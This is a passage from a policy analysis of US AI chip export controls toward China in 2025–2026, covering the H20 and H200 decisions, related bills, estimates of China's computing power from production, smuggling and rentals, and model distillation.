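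The repeal did not yet soften policy towards China. On the same day, the Bureau warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. Towards other countries, though, the administration had changed its approach. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) linked the repeal to the large AI deals that Trump had announced with Gulf states, and described the new approach as promoting American technology abroad rather than mainly restricting it.

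Kessler's bureau promised a replacement rule but had not issued one by June 2026, when David Feith, a former National Security Council official, testified to the Senate. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, said the delay had apparently opened a large gap. The Biden administration had folded its older ban on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the Diffusion Rule. Once officials stopped enforcing that rule, a Chinese company still couldn't buy Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced generation of chips, for use in China, but its subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could buy servers full of them. The bureau did not issue guidance against this until 31 May 2026.

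### The H20 returns

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again, and said the US government had assured it that the licences would be granted. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had recently met Trump, and Phenomenal World credits his personal lobbying for the reversal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision on television. "We don't sell them our best stuff," he said, ranking the H20 fourth best. He said the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips, software and services that work together to run AI (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should take market share from Huawei while keeping its best chips from China (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips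 to China, Sacks Says*).

Lutnick also linked the decision to a trade agreement on rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. If the two were linked, the H20 sales were partly a trade concession, and the theory about dependence was not the only reason for them. Chinese pressure seems to have affected other controls too. Feith says that after Beijing threatened retaliation, the administration shelved a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one.

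On 23 July, about a week after the H20 announcement, the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration promised to expand export controls and enforcement to deny China and other "foreign adversaries" access to American AI compute. Defense One (2025) reported that the plan also proposed putting location verification features on advanced chips to make smuggling easier to detect. These promises are hard to reconcile with the sale of H20s unless the H20 was too old to count as advanced, which critics of the sale disputed.

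Twenty of them signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), including Feith, Liza Tobin of the Center for a New American Security, and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The letter argues that the H20 is better than the banned H100 at running trained models. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies for AI safeguards, but its letter is almost entirely about military and economic competition. It makes none of the safety arguments for an American lead, though a signatory who cared most about AI safety could still support its request.

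In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025) reported that he had asked Huang for 20%. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s that year, 15% of which would be $2.4 billion. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the payment was a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. He also compared risking national security for revenue to cutting the defence budget.

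The payment gave the government a financial reason to approve licences, because refusing one now cost the Treasury money as well as the company. A small payment was unlikely to decide policy by itself, but it gave future buyers and sellers reason to think that they could pay to have a security restriction lifted.

### The argument for selling

Sacks and Huang have a better case than the word "addicted" suggests. Chinese companies will use AI chips whatever the United States does, so Washington can only influence whose chips they use. If it bans sales of American chips to China, Huawei gets a large home market without its strongest competitor. The money from that market pays for better chips, which Huawei can sell in other countries.

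Developers write and tune their programs for a particular maker's chips and tools, and moving them to another maker's takes time and money. A Chinese company that keeps using Nvidia has less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei, and its engineers find fewer faults for Huawei to fix. Even good Chinese models could depend on American hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia advertised how much faster its newest servers ran a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) noted.

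Sales to China also help pay for Nvidia's research, and China's continued dependence on American chips gives Washington something to withhold in a crisis. Nvidia warned of a repeat of what happened with 5G mobile networks, where it said America had lost its lead. Huang has called the controls "a failure" because they drove Chinese companies to local suppliers (Oelofse, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*).

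Many hawks could accept this reasoning for a sufficiently weak chip. Moolenaar proposed limiting exports to chips only slightly better than the best China could make. Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build", according to Quartz, "so they keep buying our chips". These rules are nearly the same, since both would raise the limit as Chinese chips improved, unlike the fixed limit of 2022. But the two men disagreed about the H20. Lutnick considered it old compared with American chips, while Moolenaar considered it far ahead of what China could produce in quantity.

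### Whether sales replace Huawei's chips or add to them

Sacks and Huang's argument for selling depends on Nvidia chips replacing Huawei chips. Suppose Chinese companies want 1,000 chips of equal quality and Huawei can make only 200. If Nvidia sells them 500, Huawei still sells all 200, and China has 700 chips instead of 200. The sale speeds up Chinese AI without hurting Huawei much. Their argument depends on a different case, in which Huawei could make all 1,000. The same sale would then take half of Huawei's market and leave China with no more chips than before.

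Pottinger called China's lack of advanced chips, and its inability to make them at scale, the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). In testimony to Congress, he quoted Chinese AI scientists who admitted that the gap remained, including one who said it might be widening. Chinese executives might exaggerate a shortage to win state support, but their companies were also trying to buy foreign chips in large numbers.

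Sacks's side could reply that Huawei's capacity isn't fixed. Huawei will build fewer factories if it expects fewer customers, so American sales today could leave it smaller later. This is probably their best answer, but it depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies choose their suppliers. The government can tell them to buy from Huawei as well, and Khawam says it reportedly required some of them to buy domestic chips alongside their imports. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls, so its drive for self-sufficiency doesn't depend on being refused foreign goods.

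A chip shortage in the United States also weakens the revenue argument. The July letter said Nvidia's Blackwell chips had reportedly sold out until late 2025, and that H20s used many of the same components, factories and packaging plants. If American buyers will take every chip Nvidia can make, a sale to China mostly replaces an American sale and adds little to Nvidia's research budget. Sales from existing stock are an exception because those chips are already made. By the letter's reasoning, Chinese orders could also make American AI companies wait longer or pay more for chips.

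Feith rejects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as a measure of success. American companies also sell cloud services, models and applications, and Chinese companies with better chips can compete with them around the world. A policy that won Nvidia more customers in China could therefore cause Microsoft or OpenAI to lose customers in Brazil.

The administration had already shown in April that it was willing to use its leverage by cutting China off. Each such threat makes dependence look more dangerous to the buyer, and chips already delivered keep working for years. Lutnick made matters worse by saying publicly that dependence was the aim. Some Chinese leaders found his remark insulting, according to OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, and Chinese authorities began discouraging purchases of the H20.

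### Chipmakers and AI laboratories

American companies disagreed about chip sales partly because they make money in different ways. Nvidia and AMD gain from every additional customer, and Chinese buyers make them less dependent on a few large American ones. A laboratory such as Anthropic buys computing power and sells access to models, so when a Chinese laboratory gets more chips, it faces a stronger competitor and may have to pay more for computing power.

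Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He also has safety reasons for wanting fewer competitors at the frontier. Both motives favour the same policy here, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each matters. Huang's motives are also hard to separate. He may sincerely believe that American interests require exports, but his company would earn billions from them, so senators had reason to discount his opinion. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, told reporters that he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on the question.

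### Why Republican hawks hesitated

Few Republicans who had supported the chip ban criticised Trump for relaxing it. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* describes lawmakers who wanted to keep pushing for restrictions without undermining the president's dealmaking. Democrats wanted Huang to testify about the H20 deal, but no Republican joined them. A spokesperson for Jim Banks, a Republican senator who supports limits on chip sales, said Banks trusted Trump's judgement and considered him the strongest president ever on China.

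Party loyalty explains much of this, but Republicans also had practical reasons. Trump could veto a bill that limited his powers, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Few working days remained in the 2025 session, so a chip measure had little chance unless it was part of the annual defence bill. Congress had also just let Trump repeatedly delay enforcing its law requiring TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, to be sold or banned.

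Moolenaar was a cautious exception. He addressed his letter to Lutnick instead of Trump, praised the administration's April ban, and quoted Lutnick's promise to stop China from "using our tools to compete with us". This let him oppose the decision as a departure from Trump's policy.

### The GAIN AI and SAFE Chips Acts

The GAIN AI Act, which Banks sponsored, offered Republicans a way to act without confronting the president. It would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The bill did not ban sales to China. If American demand was high enough, few chips would be left to export, but Nvidia could export any that were left under whatever licences the administration allowed.

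Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the approach, told Axios that it would let Congress "take back some control" over exports without opposing Trump's H20 policy. The approach also shifted the argument from China to American buyers, so it could appeal to people who cared little about Huawei. The measure passed the Senate, but congressional negotiators left it out of the final defence bill in December 2025 after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

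On 4 December, a day after Huang met Trump and several Republican senators, six senators from both parties introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act. It would have ordered the Commerce Department to reject, for at least 30 months, any application to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea a chip more powerful than those already permitted. It would also have required the department to give Congress 30 days' notice before changing its export rules. Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, said that America led in AI largely because it dominated global computing power.

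The GAIN AI Act would have let the president keep deciding which chips China could buy, while the SAFE Chips Act would have taken that decision away from him for most of his term. SAFE's sponsors expected Trump to approve sales of better chips to China, and he did so four days after they introduced the bill.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, and AMD its MI325X, to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, JD Supra reports. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Trump said the sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. He still ruled out selling Blackwell chips to China.

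The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence for each sale, but officials would review applications case by case instead of presuming denial if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible on performance |
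|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Limit | 21,000 | 6,500 | |

An exporter also had to show that:

- the sale would not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- total exports of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed 50% of its sales for use in the United States;
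- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep military users from renting the chips remotely; and
- an independent American laboratory had tested a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm its performance.

The condition on American orders resembles the GAIN AI Act, which the White House had just helped to defeat, except that officials could remove the condition without asking Congress. The volume cap is based on a chip's American sales since launch, so an established product gets a large allowance. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and, on a literal reading, no allowance. The rule's introduction measures the cap in units and its legal text measures it in total processing performance, but the two are equivalent for a single model of chip.

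Khawam estimates that the cap would allow China nearly 900,000 H200 chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The Diffusion Rule's standard cap for countries such as India and Poland was equivalent to about 50,000 chips over three years, though companies could get approval to exceed it. China was not guaranteed 900,000 chips, since officials could refuse any licence. Still, a limit about 18 times higher for the main rival is hard to reconcile with the aim of having the largest possible lead.

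The rule applied only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials would still presumptively deny licenses for shipments to China from other countries. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States first, where the government could test them and collect its 25% as an import tariff. This made the charge look less like a tax on exports, though critics still questioned its legality.

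### Checking the buyers

The laboratory test checks a chip's speed, which is relatively easy. Finding out who uses the chip once it reaches China is much harder. A buyer that rents out computing power must give the exporter a list of its intended remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. It must also promise not to pass models trained on the chips to anyone it has not disclosed without the Bureau's permission. A large cloud company has many customers and keeps gaining new ones, so it would struggle to keep the list complete even if it were honest.

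Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that these promises posed "significant verification challenges". Buyers could move the chips after delivery, and the most likely buyers had documented links to China's armed forces. The US Defense Department lists Tencent, for example, as a Chinese military company. Officials said they would routinely check exporters' claims, but many of those claims would depend on information from the Chinese buyer.

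Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued that better drafting would not fix the rule. He thought it had shown that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". He would ban all such sales, which goes further than Moolenaar's proposal to allow chips slightly better than China's own. If McGuire is right that officials can't control what happens to a chip after it is sold, they should worry less about how the buyer promises to use it and more about how much it would add to China's total computing power.

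Kessler defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. This is a fair objection to a fixed limit, which covers more ordinary chips every year, but it doesn't justify raising the limit so far above what China could make for itself.

### Beijing's hesitation

After Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders. They later gave some companies conditional approval. Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). As of April 2026, no H200s had arrived in China.

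Beijing's reluctance to import American chips gives Sacks some support, because it evidently thought that imports could hurt Huawei. But a government willing to refuse the chips is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on them. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better".

McGuire thought the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because Chinese companies badly needed more computing power. Feith suggested that some officials were holding out for Blackwell chips, or that companies were already getting better chips through smuggling, foreign purchases and remote access. American licensing terms also slowed the sales. Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" those terms.

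## What the evidence shows about denying chips

Much of the dispute over the H20 and H200 was about facts, such as how short of computing power China was and whether the controls were helping Huawei. Researchers have since estimated how many chips China makes, smuggles and rents, so some of these claims can now be checked. It is harder to tell whether having fewer chips has made Chinese AI worse.

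Most of the estimates use the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. This unit does not account for memory or software. An H20, for example, counts as about 0.15, although it is very good at running finished models.

### Chips made in China

In June 2026 Feith told the Senate that Huawei would probably make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States that year. The figure comes from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a paper by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wanted to keep a cut-down Blackwell chip out of China. The paper compared analysts' forecasts of Huawei's output, equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 6.89 million for American companies. Feith's figure was therefore a forecast nearly eight months old, and it left out Huawei's Chinese competitors,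 which together made perhaps half as much as Huawei.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that mainly collects data on AI, has a newer and higher estimate. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% within Epoch's range. It would be a smaller percentage of total American output, because Google and Amazon design AI chips too.

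Epoch reached this estimate by working out where Huawei could get memory, which limits its production more than anything else.

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, available from Chinese makers | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 restrictions took effect, and Epoch expects this stock to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is some of the best evidence that a control works, because it identifies a part that Huawei lacks and a rule that stops Huawei from buying it. But the restrictions came late enough for Chinese companies to stockpile HBM for 1 to 2 million Huawei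 chips.

Huawei got around an earlier control in a similar way. Its chips for 2024 and 2025 relied on a stock of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said Huawei's production would have been much lower without them. Some of what analysts count as Chinese output was made abroad and obtained despite the controls.

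Counting chips instead of computing power makes Chinese companies look much stronger. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expects them to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, about 13% of the world market. This is compatible with Epoch's estimate. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the rated speed, so Huawei's total rated computing power is about a twenty-eighth of Nvidia's.

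### How good the chips are

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compared the published product plans of Nvidia and Huawei. He found that Nvidia's best chip had about five times the total processing performance of Huawei's at the end of 2025, and would have seventeen times as much by late 2027 if both companies kept to their plans. McGuire was arguing for keeping the existing controls rather than loosening them for the H200. His figures come from the companies themselves, but either company could miss its planned dates.

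He also underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. To be safe, he included a scenario in which it made 800,000 in 2025, which he described as twice the highest public estimate. Epoch now thinks Huawei made about that many. His conclusion still holds, because he had calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

Reviewers disagree about how Huawei's newest chip compares with Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, ranks the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch gives the Ascend 950 half the performance of an H100. Much of the difference comes from numerical precision. The Ascend 950 can perform 2 quadrillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers but only 1 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers. The H100 does about 2 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers and has no 4-bit mode. The two chips are therefore about equally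 fast at their fastest settings, but the H100 is about twice as fast when both use 8-bit numbers.

Epoch estimates that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting many more chips into one system, which uses more electricity and needs more complicated software. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers couldn't get a training run to finish. But in June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022. Chinese chips are evidently good enough to train a large model, at least for a company willing to accept their drawbacks.

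### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's.

Epoch combined two methods to make the estimate. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared or went to smugglers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch thinks is between 10% and 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25% and 1.5 million at 10%. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how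 many chips each might sell.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged chips. One involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and the other employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Both were still allegations when Epoch published. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a similar estimate of about 452,000, but both estimates drew on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public.

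Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but large-scale chip smuggling through Malaysia would be expected to produce a gap like this one, which exceeds $3 billion.

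Feith treats smuggling as a sign that the controls are having an effect, since buyers wouldn't resort to it if they didn't need the chips. He has a point. Smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and companies' willingness to pay that premium is better evidence of a shortage than executives' complaints. But if buyers can get hundreds of thousands of chips by paying double, the controls mainly raise the price of chips rather than block access to them.

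### Rented chips

Renting chips may have given China more computing power than smuggling them has, and most of the renting is legal. In one $1.2 billion deal, Tencent got access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres.

ChinaTalk combined this with China's other sources of chips.

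| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk, which wants cloud companies to report their Chinese customers, calls the rental figure "the mother of all uncertainties". It added up known projects and multiplied the total by a guess to account for unknown ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the figure between 670,000 and 9 million. Her upper number is all the computing power that cloud companies had available to rent. She thinks the truth is probably near the lower number, which comes from press reports. King believes the controls on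 buying chips are mostly working, but renting could already have increased China's computing power by more than 60%.

A colleague of ChinaTalk's author tried to check the total of 2.8 million by estimating how much AI China uses, and got the same number. But ChinaTalk had to assume that only 20% of Chinese chips were busy at any moment. At 30% the estimate falls to 1.9 million, and at 10% it rises to 5.6 million.

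ChinaTalk also suggested, probably wrongly, that distance would prevent Chinese companies from training large models in foreign data centres. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with one another, so it matters little that the engineers are in Beijing. Alibaba and ByteDance are reportedly already training large models abroad. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

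The owner of a rented chip can switch it off, which for the United States is one advantage of renting chips over selling them. This helps only if someone knows who is using the chip, and cloud companies generally aren't required to find out.

### The size of the lead in chips

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch's analysis of customs records and Chinese production. These shares don't include rentals. The gap should be wider for newly made chips, because legal sales to China have almost stopped.

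Smuggling can quickly shrink the American lead in computing power, as IFP's scenarios for 2026 show. If China got no American chips, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China. If smugglers took just 4% of American production, the ratio would fall to about 12. IFP expected Chinese companies to make only 167,000 B300-equivalents, while 4% of American production is about 276,000, so smuggling on that scale would more than double China's supply. IFP used these numbers to argue against sales, but they are an equally good argument for spending on enforcement.

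### From chips to models

Analysts often measure the American lead in AI models as the number of months between the first American model to reach some standard and the first Chinese one. For example, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released the roughly comparable R1 about four months later.

R1 came much sooner than the American lead in chips would suggest. McGuire reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year. If nothing else mattered, a country whose largest run was a tenth the size of the American one would be about 19 months behind. The delay was shorter partly because a country with few chips can still use many of them to train one model. DeepSeek said that it trained V3, the base model for R1, in 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. A cluster of 10,000 chips could do this in about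 12 days, and Chinese companies had legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States banned the sales. DeepSeek's count of hours leaves out failed experiments, and ChinaTalk suspects that it is understated.

The lag also depends on the test. A Chinese model could be a few months behind in mathematics and much further behind in hacking, where American laboratories may restrict what ordinary customers can see and copy. An average across general tests would hide the larger lag in hacking, which a security official would care about more.

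### Kimi K3 and distillation

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that impressed Silicon Valley. Within about a week Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of using banned chips and copying an American model, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. He said the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell generation, and had also used such chips in Thailand. Buying the servers would have needed a licence, whereas renting chips in Thailand is usually legal, so the two claims about chips have different implications for policy.

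Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* relayed a report by The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. No single supplier had enough, so Moonshot combined chips from at least two Chinese cloud companies. The Next Web also described an arrangement for about 20,000 older Nvidia chips from Alibaba, though their location was unclear. Earlier, in February 2026, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Blackwells, but would not say how the government knew.

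If these accounts are right, they weaken both sides' arguments. They undermine the claim that Chinese laboratories no longer need American chips, since Moonshot went to great trouble to get them and reportedly wants more for its next model. They also show that the controls did not stop Moonshot from assembling enough chips to train one very large model. The shortage was more obvious once people started using K3. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours because it had too few chips to serve them, and other companies were waiting up to six months for large Chinese AI servers.

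Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The laboratory that built the strong model may have needed extensive trial and error to make it solve hard problems, but a developer that copies the successful solutions can skip most of the failures.

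Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Kratsios said he did not object to that. He accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, but The Next Web noted that he gave no evidence. Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts to distil Anthropic's Claude models.

Distillation could explain how a country with far fewer chips stays only a few months behind. A country that relied on it would struggle to get ahead, because it can only copy models that already exist. A developer still needs chips to train its own model and serve customers. But chip controls do little to prevent distillation, which depends on access to the American model, so a small lag may be better evidence of how well American companies police their accounts than of the effect of chips.

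### What would have happened without the controls

A small gap between American and Chinese models is compatible with three accounts of the chip controls. Chips may matter less than Washington thought, they may matter a great deal but China may have got enough of them anyway, or the controls may have worked and kept China from drawing level or going ahead. The size of the gap alone can't show which account is right, because nobody can observe what it would have been without the controls.

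Changes in China's supply of chips would be more informative. The leaks here are smuggling and foreign rentals.

| Explanation | If the leaks stopped | If China legally got many more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips matter little | The lag hardly changes | The lag hardly changes |
| China evaded the controls | The lag grows | The lag hardly changes, since China already had enough |
| The controls kept the gap open | The lag grows | The lag shrinks |

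Large H200 deliveries would have tested how access to chips affects Chinese models, but none had arrived by April 2026. A law against remote access to chips would also test this, if officials enforced it. The effects of either would take a year or more to appear in new models, and American companies would have to keep their defences against distillation roughly constant in the meantime. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether Chinese models had fallen behind because their developers had lost chips or because they had lost access to Claude.

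A quicker approach would be to compare Chinese companies with each other. If those with large clusters abroad consistently produced better models than equally talented competitors without them, that would suggest chips were holding the others back. It would not be conclusive, because the better companies may also find it easier to rent chips. The end of the HBM stockpile will allow another comparison. If Epoch is right that Huawei will have trouble replacing that memory in 2027, companies that depend on Huawei's chips should struggle more than those that rent Nvidia's.

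The evidence so far best fits one account of the controls for training models and another for serving customers. Moonshot apparently evaded the controls well enough to train K3, but it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Scientific American that the controls had constrained Chinese laboratories' computing power and that "they talk about it all the time". If Ding is right that wide adoption matters more than invention, a shortage of chips for serving customers could hurt China more than being a few months behind on tests. *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, though lower Chinese prices could explain much of the gap.

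### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

The State Council listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in 2017, so Beijing plainly wanted its own chips before 2022. Critics of the controls can accept this, because their best argument is about Chinese companies. Those companies had little reason to buy from Huawei while Nvidia sold them something better. The controls gave them one, because a company that can't rely on Washington to keep allowing sales will accept a worse chip from a supplier it can count on.

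A good deal of evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the largest source of AI computing power in China. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to Forkast. The same article cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Chinese suppliers' share will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027. Epoch adds that the controls push more work onto Huawei's chips, which exposes faults for its engineers to fix. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that scarcity also encouraged Chinese laboratories to invent more efficient methods, which they then published. These are correlations, and Chinese companies might have improved anyway.

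Market share also exaggerates Chinese chipmakers' progress. If Nvidia leaves China, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei makes no more chips than before, and China has fewer chips overall. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reported in the summer of 2026 that Chinese AI companies were short of chips while Chinese chipmakers' profits soared.

Feith's examples of solar panels, batteries and other industries that never faced comparable controls show that China can become self-sufficient without such controls, and that selling to China doesn't guarantee lasting dependence. They don't show that controls have no effect on how quickly China becomes self-sufficient. He also picked successes, whereas China has tried for years to build passenger jets without foreign engines and has found it much harder.

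China could become self-sufficient in chips and still be far behind. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but four to six times all the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks China has now, including what it rents, and Washington could not take it away. People who think security depends on the ratio between the two countries would call this a success for the controls, but those who worry about particular capabilities, such as designing weapons or breaking into power grids, would want to know how many chips those require, and China might have plenty.

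Different controls also have different effects on Chinese industry. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on memory and chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. The self-sufficiency argument is therefore strong against a policy that blocks the chips but allows the machines, which would create demand for Chinese chips and help Chinese factories meet it. Feith thinks American policy is too close to this. He told the Senate that China was still buying enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment, some from American companies that shipped it from other countries and some from suppliers in Japan and the Netherlands. IFP wants to bar all sales to China of the immersion lithography machines that Chinese factories use to make advanced chips. Washington would need the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate, or would have to coerce them.

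## Alliances between states, 2019 to 2026

No country makes an advanced AI chip by itself, so the United States can keep such chips from China only if several other governments cooperate. Since 2019 it has sought their help through private pressure, parallel export rules, chip deals and a declaration of shared aims. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would set a deadline for allies to cooperate.

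### Making one chip

Nvidia designs the H200 in California but has no factory that could make it. It sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds up the circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. Most layers go through a similar cycle:

1. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film. The makers include Applied Materials, an American company, and Tokyo Electron.
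2. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. TSMC buys its best scanners from ASML.
3. An etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Lam Research, another American company, and Tokyo Electron both make these.
4. Inspection machines, many of them from the American company KLA, look for faults.

The finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

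Lithography is the hardest step to replace. Only ASML sells scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength can print the finest lines. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these are immersion machines, which sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Both ASML and Japan's Nikon make them. ASML depends on German companies for optics and lasers, and builds light sources in San Diego.

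If the United States alone banned sales of etching machines to China, an American company would lose a customer, but Chinese factories could buy from Tokyo Electron instead, so China would lose little. The United States also has no leading maker of lithography scanners to restrict. But Dutch and Japanese machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a legal claim over them. The United States chose not to press that claim in December 2024, when it exempted both countries from its new rules on foreign-made equipment.

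### The Dutch and Japanese controls

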